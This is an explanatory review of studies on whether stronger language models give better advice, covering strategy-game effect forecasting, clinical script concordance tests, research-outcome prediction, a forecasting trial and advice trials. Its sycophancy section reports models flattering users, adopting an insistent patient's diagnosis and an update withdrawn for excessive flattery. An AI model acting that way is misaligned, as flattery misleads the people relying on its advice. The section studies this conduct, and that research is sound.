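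These scores measure how accurately a model forecasts the outcome of each option, but a health ministry deciding whether to vaccinate needs to know the difference between the outcomes. Suppose 1,500 people would fall ill without a vaccine and 900 with it, a benefit of 600 fewer illnesses. A model that forecasts 1,000 and 400 is off by 500 both times but gets the benefit right. A model that forecasts 1,400 and 1,000 is off by only 100 both times but puts the benefit at 400, which is a third too low.

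### Right direction, wrong size

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, scored the difference itself. They saved a strategy game at some point, made one change, such as adding money to a treasury, and ran the game forward with and without it. Eleven models forecast both versions. If $d$ is the real effect of the change and $\hat d$ the effect implied by a model's two forecasts, the score is

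$$1 - \frac{\sum|\hat d - d|}{\sum|d|}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If the true effect is +10 and the model predicts +25, the score is −0.5, even though the direction is right.

Most models predicted the direction better than chance, but all eleven scored below zero on size in the main setting, from −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b to −0.08 for Claude Opus 5. Assuming that a change would have no effect would have been more accurate than using their estimates. The models' main fault was overreaction. They changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which had little or no bearing on the outcome, as for real ones.

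Lee and colleagues had run a small pilot in June with Claude Opus 4.5, with slightly different results. Adding a condition with no content left the model's accuracy unchanged, but a real change of government in the game made its forecasts much worse, so the conditional wording itself was evidently not the problem.

General capability seems to help with size more than with direction. Across the eleven models in *CivWorldBench*, the rank correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, is about 0.76 for the size score and 0.37 for the direction score. Both figures are rough because there are so few models.

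Adding a scaffold made more difference than the choice of model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol analysis tools and a manual covering the game's rules and patterns from other games. Its size score rose from −0.60 to +0.13, well above the best unaided model's score. Random variation between runs limits even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39. Li and colleagues did not train any model on the effects of interventions, so the experiment doesn't show what targeted training could add.

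The researchers also tested advice directly by having four models advise an AI agent, which always ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent made a plan for the game, received forecasts and suggestions from one of the models, and then revised the plan. The researchers compared the result with a plan the agent had revised without advice.

| Adviser | General index | Forecasting | Inferring hidden facts | Predicting effects | Gain in game score |
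|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 40 | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |

The percentages show how much of the gap between a simple baseline and the estimated ceiling each model closed. Kimi K3 was the best forecaster and the worst adviser. The ranking of advisers matches the ranking in only one column, the one for hidden facts, such as how aggressive a rival civilisation is. With four advisers and several columns, this match could easily be luck. Even so, the ranking of advisers does not support choosing an adviser by its forecasting record or its general capability alone.

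In one case, advice from Claude Opus 5 saved two cities. The agent had misread a conditional probability of losing a city as a certainty. Opus 5 corrected the error and had the agent spend its remaining gold on one well-fortified defender.

### Clinical judgement under uncertainty

Doctors also have to decide how much a new fact should change their minds. A *script concordance test* measures this by giving the test-taker a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The test-taker rates how the information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the treatment, from −2 (much lower) to +2 (much higher), with 0 for no change.

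The questions have no single right answer, so examiners compare each response with those of an expert panel. Usually, the panel's most common answer earns full credit and other answers earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17. A model that gets the direction right but always answers +2 would score poorly.

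McCoy and colleagues published a test of this kind for language models in 2025, with 750 questions from ten medical datasets. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results for ten models, including these five:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
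| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

The comparison group consisted of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 qualified physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or qualified physicians. All the models scored much lower than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

Reasoning models normally beat GPT-4o on such exams, but only o3 did on this one. According to the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, o1-preview's result contrasted with its performance on other medical benchmarks. In the same preprint, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.4%, slightly above the later result for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Newer models and those better at reasoning did not always show better judgement on this test.

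The explanation may be that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes. They treated irrelevant details as evidence, much as the models in the strategy game reacted to placebo edits. PcMED Project reports that models tuned for reasoning overused strong answers in particular. Training that rewards a single correct answer could plausibly cause this, because it never rewards the conclusion that a fact changes nothing. McCoy also said in ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* that some tuning meant to make models more helpful had made them more overconfident.

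The test measures agreement with experts, not accuracy about patients, so a model would lose marks for being right where the panel was wrong. Its scoring can also reward caution whether or not it is warranted, since a person who avoids answering −2 or +2 gains marks wherever experts seldom choose those answers. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

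Other clinical tests show clearer gains from capability. Mass General Brigham describes a study of 21 models in which newer ones generally did better. Overall scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete, but struggled at the start of a case, when little was known. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, measured by how consistently they gave the same answer, but even the best remained overconfident.

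Both capability and medical training helped in the largest of these comparisons. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including the script concordance test. Larger models usually did better, and models with extra medical training beat the models they were built from on nearly every measure. On open-ended tasks, which most resemble advice, the medically trained Baichuan M3 had a win rate of 0.57, against 0.52 for a general Qwen3 model of the same size. GPT-5.2, a stronger general model, reached 0.64. Most of the 30 benchmarks test medical knowledge or skills such as calculation, so these averages don't show that either factor improves judgement under uncertainty.

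A model may also give too much weight to its own earlier opinion. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) isolates this effect in models that estimate a patient's risk of needing a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure. The researchers kept the patient's data the same and varied only the risk stated in the model's supposed previous assessment, from 10% to 90%. The stated risk came with no evidence, so any change in the new estimate was due to that number alone. A doctor who asks for repeated updates on one patient could get a different answer depending on the model's first estimate.

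### Predicting which research idea will work

Choosing which experiment to run is another professional judgement, and researchers can check it against results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two methods for making a model ignore its safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They then tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

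| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.9% | 77.0% |

General models, including o3, scored close to 50% even when they could search for related papers. Targeted training therefore made far more difference than the choice among general models. But training on the same data raised the score of the stronger model, GPT-4.1, by 25 points and the weaker model's by 9, so general capability seems to have determined how much the training helped. GPT-4.1 also had almost three more years of AI research in its training data, which may explain part of the difference.

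The scoring makes the untrained models look closer to guessing than they were. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers marked the pair wrong if the two answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%. Some of the gain from training could therefore come from more consistent answers.

Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning did not work. Wen and colleagues kept only the reasoning that had led to correct answers, but the model's accuracy stayed below 50%. They suspect that a model with near-chance accuracy often reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and then learns that reasoning.

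They also compared the trained system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The majority view of five researchers was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs, too few to establish the size of the system's advantage. On unpublished ideas from another project, which no model could have read about, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

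General models did better in neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models without special training beat human experts, and a model tuned on neuroscience papers did better still. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small tuned models matched or outperformed frontier models at judging AI research ideas. Tuning helped in all three studies, but how well general models did without it depended on the task.

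### A trial with 991 forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran a randomised trial of chatbot advice in November 2023 (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Participants could consult a chatbot while they forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the number of commercial flights worldwide and the dollar's price in roubles.

The study used three chatbots. The first was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. The second was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third, given to the control group, was an older, much weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

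The researchers measured the distance between each forecast and the true value, limited the most extreme errors, and divided by the spread of errors in the control group, so a lower score means a more accurate forecast.

| | Control | Careful assistant | Flawed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person's error, all questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person's error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
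| Error of the group's median forecast, all questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error of the group's median forecast, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The average person's error fell by 24% with the careful assistant and by 28% with the flawed one, a difference that could easily be chance. This is surprising because the flawed assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean by 471%, compared with 20% for the careful assistant.

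One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted the comparison. The answer was an enormous number in the units used, and some participants may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. People with the flawed assistant did better on it because their forecasts were far higher. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues chose to exclude the question after seeing the data, so these figures are weaker evidence than the main result.

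They suggest that people benefited from discussing numbers with a capable model, even a biased one, but the medians fit a simpler explanation. Participants could type any number, and someone who has no idea how many flights there are in a day may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Even a biased assistant supplies a number of roughly the right size. That would greatly reduce the average error without helping the median, because wild guesses have little effect on a median. The results fit this pattern once the Bitcoin question was left out. The biased assistant still helped the average person, but it made the group's median forecast almost twice as bad.

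An assistant that helps each person individually might therefore harm an organisation that combines many people's forecasts. The careful assistant did not cause this kind of harm.

The trial found no sign that the assistants helped weaker forecasters more than stronger ones, although the researchers measured skill with only a few short questions. They left out 161 of the 1,152 people they recruited, mostly for failing an attention check or not using the chatbot. If a dull chatbot put off different kinds of people than an engaging one did, the remaining groups would no longer be strictly comparable.

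### Business and medical advice

Trials outside forecasting have been less encouraging. Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4, available through WhatsApp, and gave others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to business performance. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained, while struggling owners did worse than they would have with the guide.

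The results may differ from those of the forecasting trial because business owners chose which problem to raise and which suggestion to follow, while every forecaster answered the same six questions. A list of ten reasonable suggestions is most useful to an owner who can tell which one suits their business.

Bean and colleagues found an even larger gap between how well models do alone and how well people do with their help. They gave members of the public in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models identified a relevant condition in nearly every scenario when given the full text. People who used the same models identified one far less often, and did no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked.

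Information can get lost in both directions between the user and the model. A user who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave out the decisive one, and may not recognise the right suggestion among several. Neither problem appears in a benchmark where the model receives a complete case. A model that asked better questions could fix the first problem, but asking good questions is a different skill from diagnosis, and developers may have to train for it separately.

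### Sycophancy

An adviser can also fail by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Training on human approval can cause it. Suppose raters hold a mistaken belief and approve of 80% of answers that agree with them but only 60% of answers that correct them. A model trained to maximise approval will learn to agree with them, even if it has the knowledge to correct them. Rewards based on real outcomes, such as those used to train forecasters, don't have this flaw, because agreeing with someone doesn't make an event more likely.

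In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

Greater capability could make a model more or less sycophantic. A stronger model is better at detecting users' mistakes, but also at working out what they would like to hear. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinion. That result is too old to settle the question for current models. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but it had also trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalised sycophantic answers. The improvement is evidence that targeted training works, but it doesn't show what effect greater capability would have had without it.

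For advice, it matters most whether a model gives in under pressure. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) sets out a way to test this in medicine. A model reads a case and lists its five most likely diagnoses, with its confidence in each. A simulated patient then states a belief about what is wrong and repeats it with growing insistence over three more turns. The researchers record whether the model's leading diagnosis changes, and separately whether it adopts the patient's belief. The distinction matters because a model that switches to a diagnosis the patient didn't suggest is unsure of its own judgement rather than flattering the patient, and correcting that might need different training.

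### Does a stronger model make a better adviser?

None of these trials isolates how a model's capability affects the people it advises. In the forecasting trial, the control group's model was weaker than GPT-4 Turbo and was also instructed not to forecast, so the benefit could have come from the better model, from being given numerical forecasts, or from both. Bean and colleagues came closest, since they assigned users to one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. No group beat the control group, but all three models are now old.

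Epocrates summarises a 2026 study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, working alone, scored 89% on medical cases about treatment. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%, and physicians with conventional resources scored 34%. Physicians with o1 might have scored close to 89%, or they might have overruled it and stayed near 41%. We can't tell from this comparison, because the groups differed both in the model used and in whether a physician made the final decision.

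To separate the effects of general capability and targeted training, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a weaker or stronger model, either with or without training in giving advice, and then measure the decisions people make. Such trials are rare partly because they need many participants. Schoenegger and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,148 to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample, so detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which might be the gap between two successive models, would take about 4,600 people.
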